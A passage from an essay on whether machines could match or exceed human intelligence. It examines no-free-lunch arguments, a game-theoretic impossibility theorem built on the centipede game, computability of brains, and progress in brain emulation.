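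In December 2025 LeCun called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind objected. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025), Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but thinks LeCun is confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He considers a brain general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors respond that people never have enough of these, so in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

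LeCun seems to be right about practice, but if people are specialised, they should be easier to beat. His favourite example is chess, at which an ordinary computer program easily beats the world's best player. Kelly places human intelligence in a corner of the space of possible minds, and a machine whose abilities covered that corner and more would surpass people without being universal. Chollet accepts this possibility. He writes that there is "no *a priori* reason" to think human efficiency is an upper bound, and that engineers may one day build systems that generalise better than people or cover more kinds of task.

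### Trade-offs and budgets

In a 2017 essay, now in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposes a looser "No Free Lunch principle" that covers evolution, engineering and minds. He doesn't rely on the theorem itself because he recognises that it treats all possibilities alike. His analogy is a superorganism that is fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. It would have to stand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, multiply faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel thinks one can define such a creature but evolution could never produce it, and that the same is true of a mind that plays perfect Go, bluffs at poker, tells funny stories, moves gracefully and factors enormous numbers. Even if someone built a passable generalist, he argues, specialists would outcompete it.

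Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that if a system spreads a finite supply of energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero. They add that training a network on several tasks at once can make it worse at each, because the tasks compete for the same parameters. They therefore doubt that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry could match a specialist at either.

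The argument is plausible if the specialist is another machine with the same resources, but a person may have fewer resources or use them less efficiently. Suppose a person and a machine each have ten units of effort to divide between chess and poetry, and each unit earns one point. If the person scores 6 at chess and 4 at poetry, the machine can't win at both. A machine with 12 units can, by scoring 7 and 5. If the person turns effort into skill less efficiently and scores only 4 and 3, a machine with ten units can also win at both. A reader of Hoel's essay makes this objection in a comment: there may be a limit beyond which improving at one task means getting worse at another, but people could be far below it.

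The amount of energy available also matters in practice. A brain runs on about 20 watts. A data centre that draws 20 megawatts could give each of a thousand specialised programs a thousand times as much power as a brain uses. Computers may need that much more energy to do the same work, so this doesn't guarantee that the programs would outperform people, but finite energy alone doesn't rule it out. People also perform only a finite number of the infinitely many conceivable tasks.

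Organisms are also a poor guide to software. An animal can't have both thick blubber and a body that sheds heat easily, but a computer can store a chess program next to a translation program without making either worse. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for this, since their doubt about proteins and laundry doesn't apply to a system that sends each task to a specialised part of itself, like the box that switched between machines M and N. Their goal for the field is an AI that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do. Hoel has partly changed his mind. In a later note to his essay, he grants that single AI systems now do well at many tasks without switching between modules, and that AI will probably equal people in general ability in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

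Yampolskiy goes further, arguing that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to an AI that can choose among many algorithms. That isn't quite right, because its method of choosing is itself an algorithm. Wolpert shows that, averaged over all problems, choosing the algorithm that did best in tests works no better than choosing the one that did worst. Choosing the best works in the real world because algorithms that do well in tests usually keep doing well. So the box of specialists depends on the same regularities as any other learner, and so does a person deciding which expert to consult.

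### The impossibility of large machines

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a parody published on April Fools' Day a few weeks before Kelly's article, offers seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a person. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because largeness might be height, weight, volume or the logarithm of girth times the square of height, so any future machine will surely be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. According to a footnote, lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

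This is Kelly's first claim applied to size, where it is obviously wrong, because size has many measures and a container ship is larger than a person on all the usual ones. The parody therefore works against any argument that concludes nothing can be ahead on every dimension just because there are many dimensions. Other sections of the paper mock equally weak arguments by applying them to size: that people can't build anything bigger than an adult because they don't understand how a fertilised egg grows into one, that human size has no upper limit because people can stand on chairs, and that a person and a machine together are always larger than the machine alone.

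The satire is less effective against arguments about trade-offs. A shipbuilder with a fixed amount of steel can't make a ship longer without making something else smaller, and the satire doesn't answer a sceptic who thinks minds are limited in the same way. The reply to that sceptic is that the amount of steel isn't fixed, because the shipbuilder can buy more. The satire also doesn't answer arguments that rest on a proof. Its section on Gödel is deliberate nonsense about quantum integrals and doesn't address whether people can know that a system is consistent. The example of the ship shows only that some popular arguments against superintelligence would also rule out ships, not that superintelligence is possible. The writer Gwern, who in 2024 had an AI write a sequel called *On the Impossibility of Superintelligent Rubik's Cube Solvers*, describes the original's targets as arguments that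 prove too much or are biased towards humans.

### Every conceivable problem, or every human one

The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learner that is at least as good as every other on all conceivable prediction problems, whatever its resources. But nearly all of those problems have no pattern to find, so a learner that does better on one of them has only guessed luckily. Even Good's machine only had to surpass people at things that people do, which rarely include predicting noise.

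For the tasks people care about, the sceptics have shown only that a specialist will often beat a generalist with equal resources, so the best machine at a given task may be one that does little else. To show that humans will keep a lasting lead, they would need to find a task on which human assumptions fit the world better than those of any machine engineers could build. The best candidates are probably tasks that depend on human taste, such as telling a joke that a particular audience will find funny. Comedians have brains much like their audience's, so they can first test the joke on themselves. A machine would have to learn what people find funny from their reactions, which may be hard, but neither the theorem nor the trade-offs make it impossible.

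## Tasks that a machine must lose by construction

It is easy to prove that a particular machine will fail at a task if the task's rules guarantee the failure, whereas nobody can prove that a machine will never be as funny as the best comedian. Suppose machine M gets this task: "Answer 0 or 1, and give the answer that M does not give." If M answers 0, the right answer was 1, and if it answers 1, the right answer was 0. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because the rule applies to whichever answer M ends up giving. Greater intelligence doesn't help either, since M may understand the task perfectly and foresee its failure but still fail. If M told another machine or a person which answer it was about to give, they could succeed at the same task. Even a one-line program that always answers 1 succeeds if M answers 0.

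The same trick works against people. Ana must fail to "give the answer that Ana does not give", however clever she is, just as Lucas cannot consistently assert Whiteley's sentence about him.

In general, let T(A) be the task of giving the answer that agent A does not give. A always fails at T(A), but some possible agent B succeeds by giving the other answer, so A does not weakly dominate B. Since A can be any agent, no agent dominates all others once tasks may refer to the agents who perform them. The box containing M and N succeeds at T(M) if it passes the question to N, but it still fails at the task of giving the answer that the box does not give.

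On the most literal reading, this rules out Good's machine, but it gives people no advantage. The trick also works against only one machine at a time. If M answers 0 and N answers 1, then N passes the test that M fails, and nobody can give an answer that differs from both. The task "name a number that no machine names" excludes all machines at once, but "name a number that no human names" excludes people in the same way.

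A program can respond sensibly to such questions even when it can't get them right. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. Some of these statements are true exactly when the reasoner assigns them a probability below 50%. Its probabilities for those statements approach 50%.

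### The centipede game

Ismail's impossibility theorem uses a game instead of a trick question. In the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal devised, two players take turns to stop the game or let it continue. The pot grows with each turn, but a player who continues risks a smaller payoff if the other player stops next. With the payoffs that Ismail uses, a game of six turns looks like this:

| Where the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
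|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 (first player stops) | 2 | 1 |
| Turn 2 (second player stops) | 1 | 4 |
| Turn 3 (first player stops) | 4 | 3 |
| Turn 4 (second player stops) | 3 | 6 |
| Turn 5 (first player stops) | 6 | 5 |
| Turn 6 (second player stops) | 5 | 8 |
| Nobody stops | 8 | 7 |

At turn 6, the second player gets 8 points by stopping and 7 by continuing. If the first player expects the second to stop there, the first should stop at turn 5 and get 6 points, since continuing would give 5. The second player should then stop at turn 4, and so on back to turn 1, where the first player stops and gets 2 points while the second gets 1.

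A best response is a strategy that earns as much as possible against the other player's strategy. Two players are in a Nash equilibrium when each is best-responding to the other. In every Nash equilibrium of this game, the game ends at turn 1, yet two players who keep going to the end get 8 and 7.

Real people do much better than the equilibrium. Ismail cites a review by Krockow, Colman and Pulford of nearly all published centipede experiments from 1992 to 2016. When the pot grows, people overwhelmingly continue at their first turn. In games like this one, where the pot grows steadily, the lowest average stopping point was 40% of the way through.

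### The theorem and its proof

Ismail's superhuman machine, as defined earlier, must never be outperformed by a representative human or play below the human average. The 2022 text, *Political economy of superhuman AI*, shows that no such machine exists if three assumptions about the human hold:

- Access: the human can read and copy the machine's program, though not change it, and therefore knows its strategy, including any probabilities it uses.
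- Freedom of the Mind: nobody else can access or control the human's brain, so the machine cannot copy it to predict the human's choices.
- Rationality: the human always chooses a best response to the machine's strategy.

The proof assumes that a superhuman machine exists and derives a contradiction from a long centipede game with m turns:

1. If the machine's solution has both players best-responding at every turn, the machine stops at turn 1 when it moves first. It gets only 2 points, which is below the human average.
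2. If it stops at turn 1 with a probability above 75%, it can expect less than 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (m + 2) = 2 + m/4 points, even with a perfectly cooperative partner. In a long game that is also below average. So it must continue at turn 1 at least a quarter of the time.
3. The human reads the machine's strategy and chooses a best response.
4. The machine cannot predict the human, so its own strategy is not a best response to the human's.
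5. In this game, the player who best-responds earns more than the one who doesn't, whichever of them moves first. So the human outperforms the machine, and the machine isn't superhuman after all.

Ismail later revised the argument in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, whose 2023 version has the subtitle *A Game-Theoretic No-Go Theorem*. It renames Freedom of the Mind "Strategic Unpredictability". It requires the machine to earn at least the average human payoff against some human strategy, whereas the earlier version asked experts whether the machine's play was below average. It adds the claim that the theorem is "tight", meaning that any three of the four assumptions (the three about the human, and the existence of a superhuman machine) can hold together. Ismail (2024) published the theorem with the same four assumptions in *Mathematical Social Sciences*, and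 King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024) also states that only three of them can be true at once.

The 2023 version makes an arithmetic error in putting the average human payoff above 0.8m − 0.5, which is 4.3 points in a game of six turns. A game that ends at turn n gives the players an average of n + 0.5 points, so stopping 40% of the way through gives them 0.4m + 0.5, or 2.9 points. With the correct figure, the argument that the machine must sometimes continue works only for games of about ten turns or more, not six or more as Ismail states. The argument is easy to repair because the game can be any length.

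### Does the reader of the strategy win?

A more serious problem is that a machine that can't predict the human may still sometimes play a best response, just as someone who can't predict a coin toss still guesses right half the time. The conclusion that it never does is true in this game, but for another reason. In every equilibrium the game ends at turn 1, so a machine that sometimes continues past it can't be best-responding to a human who best-responds to it. This would hold even if the machine could predict the human perfectly.

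The machine can nearly predict the human's reply, because it has its own strategy, the payoffs and the information that the human will choose whatever is most profitable. It only has to calculate which reply that is. It is therefore strange to assume that a human who has read the machine's strategy is both rational and unpredictable.

A machine can exploit this. Suppose that in the game of six turns it behaves as follows. When it moves second, it stops at turn 2 with a probability of 80% and otherwise continues to the end. When it moves first, it tosses a coin to decide whether to stop at turn 1 or continue to the end. The human reads all this and best-responds:

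- Moving first, the human can stop at once for 2 points. Continuing to the end pays 1 point with a probability of 80% and 8 points with a probability of 20%, which averages 2.4, so the human continues. The machine averages 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 7 = 4.6.
- Moving second, the human does best by waiting until turn 6. That averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 4.5, while the machine averages 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5.

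Over the two games, the machine earns 8.1 points and the human 6.9. The machine also beats the human average of 2.9 points per game, and its lead over the reader remains 1.2 points in longer games. So the player who best-responds doesn't always score more, and the 2022 proof fails.

The 2023 version avoids this counterexample by changing the definition of "outperform". In the 2022 version, one player outperformed another by earning more with the strategies they actually played. In the 2023 version, a player only needs to have a strategy that would earn more than the opponent, whether or not the player uses it. Stopping at the first opportunity every time is such a strategy for the human. It earns 4.5 points against the machine above, which earns 2.5, and it beats any machine that ever continues at turn 1.

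But this strategy makes the assumptions about the human unnecessary. The human doesn't need to read the machine's program, and a player who always stops is completely predictable. The strategy also isn't rational in Ismail's sense, since the human gives up 2.4 points to finish ahead. By Ismail's reasoning, a superhuman machine must sometimes continue at turn 1 to reach the human average, and it then loses to a player who always stops. The definition of a superhuman machine therefore contradicts itself even without the other three assumptions, so the theorem isn't tight. The new definition also allows two players to outperform each other, because if both sometimes continue, each could have won by always stopping.

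Finishing ahead is an odd goal in a game that rewards cooperation. Over two games, players who always continue get 15 points each, whereas someone who always stops gets only 6 against a partner who always continues. Ismail is right that a general intelligence should be good at cooperation as well as at chess. King's College London's *New research could reshape our understanding of AI* describes later work on a measure of success for such games. In that article, Ismail calls people "naturally good at finding mutually beneficial outcomes" and says that current AI struggles with this. Experiments can test this claim about current abilities, which doesn't depend on the theorem.

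### A program in the human's seat

The proof does not depend on M's opponent being human. The 2022 text even assumes that someone could program every strategy in the game, so a program P could replace the human, read M's strategy, calculate a best response and keep its own code secret. If the proof were sound, it would show that P outperforms M. The same reasoning would show that P outperforms a person who had to reveal their strategy to it. At best, the theorem would show that playing an open strategy against a hidden one is a disadvantage.

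Defying predictions doesn't require a human mind either. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) constructs a program that receives a prediction about itself and then does something other than what was predicted. Ismael points out in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that such a device is physically possible even in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens.

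The rationality assumption requires the human to have a best response to every possible strategy in every game of this type, including chess. No person has that ability, and anyone who did would already be superhuman at chess. Ismail compares access to the machine's strategy to consulting a chess engine during a game, but a person who consults an engine is playing with a machine's help.

### When the machine can read the human

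Suppose instead that the machine can read the human's strategy. In the six-turn game, the human plans to stop at turn 5 when moving first and at turn 4 when moving second. A machine that knows this stops one turn earlier each time, winning the first game by 6 points to 3 and the second by 4 to 3. Ismail accepts that the theorem would not hold if a machine could "program" the human's brain and predict its choices, because the machine might then outperform the human in every game.

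A person can defy the machine's predictions only if they hear them. In Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Alice predicts what Bob will do, seals her prediction in an envelope and lets him open it afterwards. If she has enough information about Bob, she needs only slightly more computing power than he has. In the centipede game, the machine has no reason to reveal its prediction. If it does, a habit of defying predictions may make the person easier to control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that a predictor can manipulate an agent by choosing what to tell it. For example, someone who always defies predictions will continue if the machine says they will stop.

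A program can make useful predictions about a person without a brain scan or perfect accuracy. Aaronson once wrote a program that asked people to press two keys in any order and tried to guess each next key. It considered only which key had usually followed the same short sequence before, and it was regularly right about 70% of the time. If each correct guess earned the program a point and each wrong guess earned the person one, the program would win by about 700 to 300 over 1,000 rounds. The person could tie on average by tossing a coin to choose each key, but a program could choose randomly just as well.

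Whether humans are unpredictable, as the theorem assumes, therefore depends on whether a machine could model a brain well enough and get the information it would need. In the 2023 text, Ismail suggests that quantum mechanics might prevent this if the brain relies on it, because nobody can exactly copy an unknown quantum state. In the 2022 text, however, Ismail treats the assumption partly as a matter of law, recommending that governments strictly regulate the digital cloning of brains, ban AI from accessing them and make research on superhuman AI widely accessible. If people need such laws to stay unpredictable, the theorem describes a way to preserve a human advantage, not a limit on what machines could do.

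### Tasks that require being human

Some tasks count as done only if a human, or even a particular person, does them. Only Ana can testify in court about what she saw on the night of a burglary, and a widower may want another person to keep him company. People value these tasks, and doing them well takes thought. A witness, for example, has to remember what happened, decide what is relevant and answer awkward questions. If machines cannot do such tasks, it would be misleading to say that they can do everything people do.

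*The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze et al., 2026) gives further reasons why people may stay involved however capable AI becomes. A doctor may still have to review and authorise an AI's treatment recommendation, because the doctor is accountable for the decision. People also sometimes work out what they want only by taking part. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks an AI for a picture of a modern coffee shop and realises, after seeing several versions, that they would prefer a cosy neighbourhood café. An AI that predicted this and produced the café at once might still disappoint them, because they hadn't yet made the comparisons that would lead them to prefer it.

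The argument against counting such tasks is that they test who someone is as well as what they can do. Ben couldn't testify as Ana, and neither could the best actor in the world, even after memorising her story and telling it perfectly. Ana's advantage is therefore over everyone else, including other people, and isn't one that humans in general have over machines. Machines can have the same kind of advantage, since only Deep Blue can offer a visitor a game against the computer that beat Kasparov.

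Separating the skill from the identity often helps. A machine with recordings of the burglary might give a fuller and more accurate account than Ana, even though it wouldn't be her testimony. If the widower enjoys the machine's messages as much as a person's until he learns that a machine wrote them, the machine has the conversational skill and lacks only the property of being human. If he finds them hollow even before he learns this, the machine is worse than a person at a cognitive task.

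The café example is harder to divide, because the client's own thinking sets the standard for success. But a human designer couldn't do that thinking for the client either. Fourati and colleagues argue that people have a lasting part in such work, but this doesn't mean that a person would do the designer's job better than a machine.

A reasonable rule is to count a task only if an answer that is right from one performer would be right from any other. This excludes the task of giving the answer that M does not give, because an answer that is right when Ana gives it would be wrong if M gave it. It also excludes giving Ana's testimony and providing the human company the widower wants. Proving theorems and diagnosing illnesses still count, and so does recognising that a machine's Gödel sentence is true, since it is true whoever asserts it. The centipede game counts too, as long as both players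 have the same access to each other's strategies. The rule removes tasks that only machines can do as well as tasks that only people can do, which counters the objection that it favours machines. Without the rule, even the best human imaginable could not be best at everything.

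## The argument that brains are physical systems governed by law

People think with brains of about 86 billion neurons, cells that pass electrical and chemical signals to one another, and nobody has found a neuron that breaks a law of physics. The critics' main objection to the impossibility arguments starts from there:

1. When people succeed at a cognitive task, physical processes in their brains and bodies produce the success.
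2. These processes follow laws, which may include an element of chance.
3. Whether a proof or a diagnosis is right doesn't depend on the material that produced it.
4. A machine made of other materials could go through processes similar enough to produce results that are just as good.
5. So a machine could succeed at any cognitive task at which people succeed.

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they accept the first two premises. The third premise holds for any task that meets the rule about right answers from the previous section. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a machine could go through similar enough processes.

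### Emulating a brain or evolving one

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defends two more specific arguments. In both, "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" means within centuries. One argument is about emulation:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
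4. So there will be AI before long, unless something keeps people from using their capacity.

Chalmers's first premise is that the brain is a machine, by which he means a complex system of parts that follow laws and interact in lawful ways. Every organ of the body appears to be such a system. His second premise is that humans will be able to emulate the brain. He argues that a simulation can follow microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone wants, and he sees no limit to progress in understanding biological machines. The third premise, that emulating the brain would produce AI, follows from his definition of emulation as a simulation detailed enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. Even if people could emulate a brain, a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban could keep them from doing so.

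Chalmers considers several objections to the argument. Penrose thinks the brain relies on non-computable quantum processes, but an artificial system could use such processes too, and the argument doesn't require an ordinary computer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticized the AI of the 1960s and 1970s, denied that the brain follows rules for manipulating symbols. Even if he was right, a machine could use other mechanisms, such as neural networks. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by what a system does, which is also the right measure for comparing performance at cognitive tasks. The last objection is that something non-physical moves the brain and that nobody could imitate it. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness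 but sees little evidence for this version, though he doesn't consider the matter settled.

His other argument is about evolution:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce AI before long.
3. So there will be AI before long, unless something keeps people from using their capacity.

Evolution produced intelligence without starting with any intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to produce it much faster. The argument's weak point is that evolution may have been lucky. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligence may evolve on hardly any planets, and that people would find themselves on one of those planets however rare they were. Because of this objection, Chalmers gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role in his reply to commentators, also titled *The Singularity*. He still agrees with Shulman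 and Bostrom that the separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses is some evidence that it isn't so rare.

Even if human intelligence was a fluke, matter can evidently form something that thinks as well as a person. A fluke would therefore cast less doubt on whether a human-level machine is possible than on whether people could find a way to build one in a reasonable time.

*Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019) is the transcript of a public event in Brooklyn with Chalmers and Daniel Dennett, philosophers who had argued about consciousness for decades. They hardly disagreed about what is possible, but they did disagree about what people would build. Dennett said that human beings are "robots made of robots made of robots" and that, in principle, someone could make us out of other materials. But he compared many imagined AI projects to a bridge across the Atlantic,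 which is possible but would cost too much and be foolish to build. He said the world already has plenty of conscious agents, and that people need intelligent tools that leave responsibility with humans. Chalmers expected armies and financial traders to give machines autonomy anyway, because waiting for a human to approve every decision slows them down.

### Determinism proves less than it seems to

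The objection often comes in a shorter form: the brain is deterministic, so a computer can copy it. But earlier states and the laws of nature can fix everything that a process does without making it computable. If it is computable, the computation may take too long to be practical. And even if the computation would be quick, nobody may be able to get the model that the computer would have to run. Four examples show how these properties come apart:

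| Process | Do earlier states fix it? | Could a program reproduce it? | Would that be practical? | Can anyone get the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lamp that flashes in second n only if program n eventually stops | yes | no | no | yes |
| An atom that may decay in the next minute | no, on the usual view | yes, its odds | yes | yes |
| A chess player that checks every line of play to the end | yes | yes | no | yes |
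| A cipher machine whose owner has lost the key | yes | yes | yes, with the key | no |

The lamp's flashes are not random, since they depend only on whether programs stop, and every program either stops or doesn't. But no program can reproduce the flashes, because that would require solving the halting problem.

The lamp is imaginary, but Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found something similar in an equation from ordinary physics. The wave equation,

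∂²u/∂t² = ∇²u,

describes how a wave such as sound spreads through space, where u is the strength of the wave at each place and time. If the wave starts at rest with a given shape, the equation has exactly one solution, so nothing is left open. Pour-El and Richards nevertheless constructed a starting shape that a program can calculate to any accuracy, although no program can do the same for the wave one unit of time later. The later wave depends on how steep the starting wave is as well as on its height, and a program that can calculate a curve's height doesn't always have a way to calculate its slope, because even a tiny ripple can be very steep.

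So determinism doesn't entail computability, but whether the result matters for brains is a separate question. *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable* (Weihrauch and Zhong, 1999) proved that the later wave is computable if the starting wave changes smoothly enough and the program is given its slope as well as its height. In a mailing-list post, *Re: non-computable waves* (2000), the philosopher Jeffrey Ketland explains that the result also depends on when two waves count as close. Pour-El and Richards's example requires close waves to have nearly the same height everywhere. If waves instead count as close when their difference carries little energy, a computable start always leads to a computable wave. For the equation describing the spread of heat, a computable start leads to a computable result on either measure.

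The physics of brain tissue is mostly the physics of charged particles attracting and repelling one another. Pratt (2008), in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics*, cites a 1983 proof by the mathematical physicist John Baez that the behaviour of any number of such particles is computable under quantum theory. The wave equation is therefore no evidence that brains do anything uncomputable, though it is a good objection to inferring computability from determinism alone.

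The shorter objection also has an unnecessary premise, because chance in the brain wouldn't stop a machine from imitating it. Suppose someone checks every second, forever, whether any atom in a radioactive sample has decayed during that second, and writes 1 if one has and 0 if none has. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains, the chance that some program produces exactly this endless sequence is zero, because there are far more endless sequences than programs. But a machine with its own radioactive sample, or another source of random numbers, can produce sequences with the same statistics. If random events in Ana's brain lead her to choose one chess opening 60% of the time and another 40%, a machine can choose between them at random with the same odds. It will often choose a different opening from hers on a particular day, but over many games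 this won't make its results better or worse.

### The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed, in different terms, that a simple idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, can calculate anything that a person can calculate by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. This proposal, the Church-Turing thesis, is only about that kind of calculation, and neither man proved anything about what brains or other physical systems can do. People often mistakenly cite the thesis as proof that a computer could simulate a brain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Jack Copeland finds this mistake in Searle and in the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, among others. He thinks it is an open question whether a complete neuroscience would need functions that no Turing machine can compute.

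In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch linked physical law to computation by proposing that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. This is now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. According to *Quantized*, Deutsch started from the observation that a person with an abacus and a chip running a flight simulator, though they do very different things, are both physical systems under the same laws. What computers can do is therefore partly a question for physics. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, because an ordinary one can't simulate quantum systems perfectly in the sense he intended.

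For a brain, the simulation would work roughly like this. Quantum theory describes the state of a closed system at time t as

ψ(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) ψ(0)

where ψ(0) is its state at the start, H describes the energy of all its parts and their interactions, and ħ is a constant of nature. Someone who knew H and ψ(0) could program a quantum computer to work out ψ(t) as accurately as they liked. A brain is not a closed system, so the calculation would also have to include the blood that reaches it and the light that enters the eyes.

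Landgrebe and Smith replied in October 2026 that the principle is a conjecture, that nobody can get the equations and starting state of a brain, and that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open world.

Nobody has proved the principle, and Landgrebe and Smith add that physics has only very incomplete models of nature, most of which suit artificial or highly idealised settings. There is also reason for caution about the word "perfectly", since most physical theories allow a quantity such as position to take any value on a continuous scale, and almost all such values have endless decimals that no program can generate. Myrvold points out that computability is a property of theories, which people formulate mathematically, and not of things. It is hard to see how any experiment could establish that nature itself is exactly computable.

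But the critics only need a simulation close enough to give equally good answers, not a perfect one, and there is some reason to expect that this is possible. The random motion of molecules constantly disturbs the voltages in brain cells. A neuron that relied on the fiftieth decimal place of a voltage would lose that information at once. Whatever makes Ana good at proving theorems must therefore keep working despite disturbances much larger than a computer's rounding errors.

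The lack of a proof of the principle also gives little support to Landgrebe and Smith's own conclusion. Brains might do something that no computer can approximate, but a claim of impossibility needs evidence that brains do. Landgrebe and Smith offer none, since they deny only that people can obtain the model.

### Getting a model of a brain

Nobody will ever measure the exact state of the 10²⁶ or so particles in a living brain. An ordinary computer could not even store such a state. A full description of n interacting quantum particles, each with only two possible states, takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles, that is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer would avoid the storage problem, but someone would still have to supply the starting state.

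Landgrebe and Smith would win the argument if the critics' case required tracking every particle in the brain. But 10²⁶ particles divided among 86 billion neurons is about 10¹⁵ per neuron, and it would be surprising if a neuron's contribution to a diagnosis depended on every particle's position. Most of the particles belong to water molecules, which change places constantly while the neuron keeps working. Researchers who want to emulate brains hope to describe each cell by far fewer properties, such as its type, its connections and their strengths.

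As Simon argued, the machine also does not have to copy a particular person. Ana and Ben can both diagnose illnesses, even though their brains differ in microscopic detail.

Evolution is the best example of creating a mind without a model of one. It produced human brains by variation and selection, with no equations for a brain and no measurement of its initial state. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that evolution isn't engineering and that it took billions of years. The time it took is a fair concern, but people can use variation and selection too. Landgrebe and Smith would then have to show that every such process would take too long, which is a different claim from saying that we lack the mathematics to model a mind.

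Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, objected to Chalmers that designing something more intelligent than a person would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers replied that people could build human-level AI with little theory, by emulating a brain through brute force, and then learn how it works by experimenting on it. He responded to the objection that brains may be too complex to emulate by giving "seat-of-the-pants estimates" of how long the work would take. He expected good simulations of single cells and their connections by 2100, and allowed another century for any structure still missing and a third century for the body and its surroundings.

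### How far brain emulation has come

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulating brains. Like Rapaport, they reserve "emulation" for a model that works the same way as the original, in their case at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary fails this test. It may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it will probably invent one.

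Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal. After the animal dies, they preserve its brain, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. They then trace every cell and connection through the images to produce a wiring map called a connectome. Finally, they build a computer model with this wiring and adjust it until its activity matches the recordings.

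The largest complete map so far is of the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced it in September 2026, after a decade of work. The map contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons. The table shows how quickly coverage falls as brains get larger.

| Animal | Single neurons recorded at once | Wiring map | Computer models |
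|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* (302 neurons) | about half | about ten complete maps | basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 80% of the brain | whole brain photographed, checking still under way | some eye movements and reactions to visual motion |
| Fruit fly | tens of thousands | complete for both sexes | responses involved in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about a million, or 1% of the brain | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | early attempts at pieces of cortex |
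| Human | tiny areas, in patients | 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain | nearly brain-sized, but with very simplified cells |

Of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that cubic millimetre of human brain, researchers have fully checked only 104.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems joined a model of a fruit fly's brain to a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the model has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and it produced several behaviours. Earlier projects had either used the worm's much smaller nervous system or trained an artificial network to move the body. Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* adds that the brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy before it had a body. Its builders used the fly's real wiring but had to use machine learning to predict which chemical signal each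 neuron sends. The behaviours it produced are also only a small part of what a fly can do, which includes learning.

The obstacles to doing the same for a person are partly money and equipment. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping a human brain's neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. The images would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives, although the best compression methods can shrink such data by a factor of up to 128. Running a simplified model of a mouse brain takes one to two terabytes of memory, several times what any single graphics chip had in 2025. With the same memory per neuron, a human brain would need 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes, which a large data centre could provide.

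A harder problem is that wiring alone doesn't tell researchers what the cells do. Researchers published the first wiring map of the worm in 1986, and forty years later the models still reproduce only basic behaviours. Electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules that determine how strongly a connection acts, and most models leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. Nobody knows which of these details matter. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect that, for physical reasons, recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult, whereas researchers can take as long as they like to map a dead one. The plan is therefore to learn from worms, fish and flies how a cell's structure determines its activity, then apply those rules to maps of larger brains.

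So far this record fits Landgrebe and Smith's pessimism about human brains quite well. But their premise is much broader: nobody can adequately model any complex system, and a fly is one. A fly emulation that behaved like a real fly in situations researchers hadn't used to adjust it would count heavily against the premise. Lasting failure with the worm, despite complete maps and recordings, would count in its favour. Either way, engineers don't have to emulate a brain to build a machine that is good at diagnosis.

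### One simulated brain in an open world

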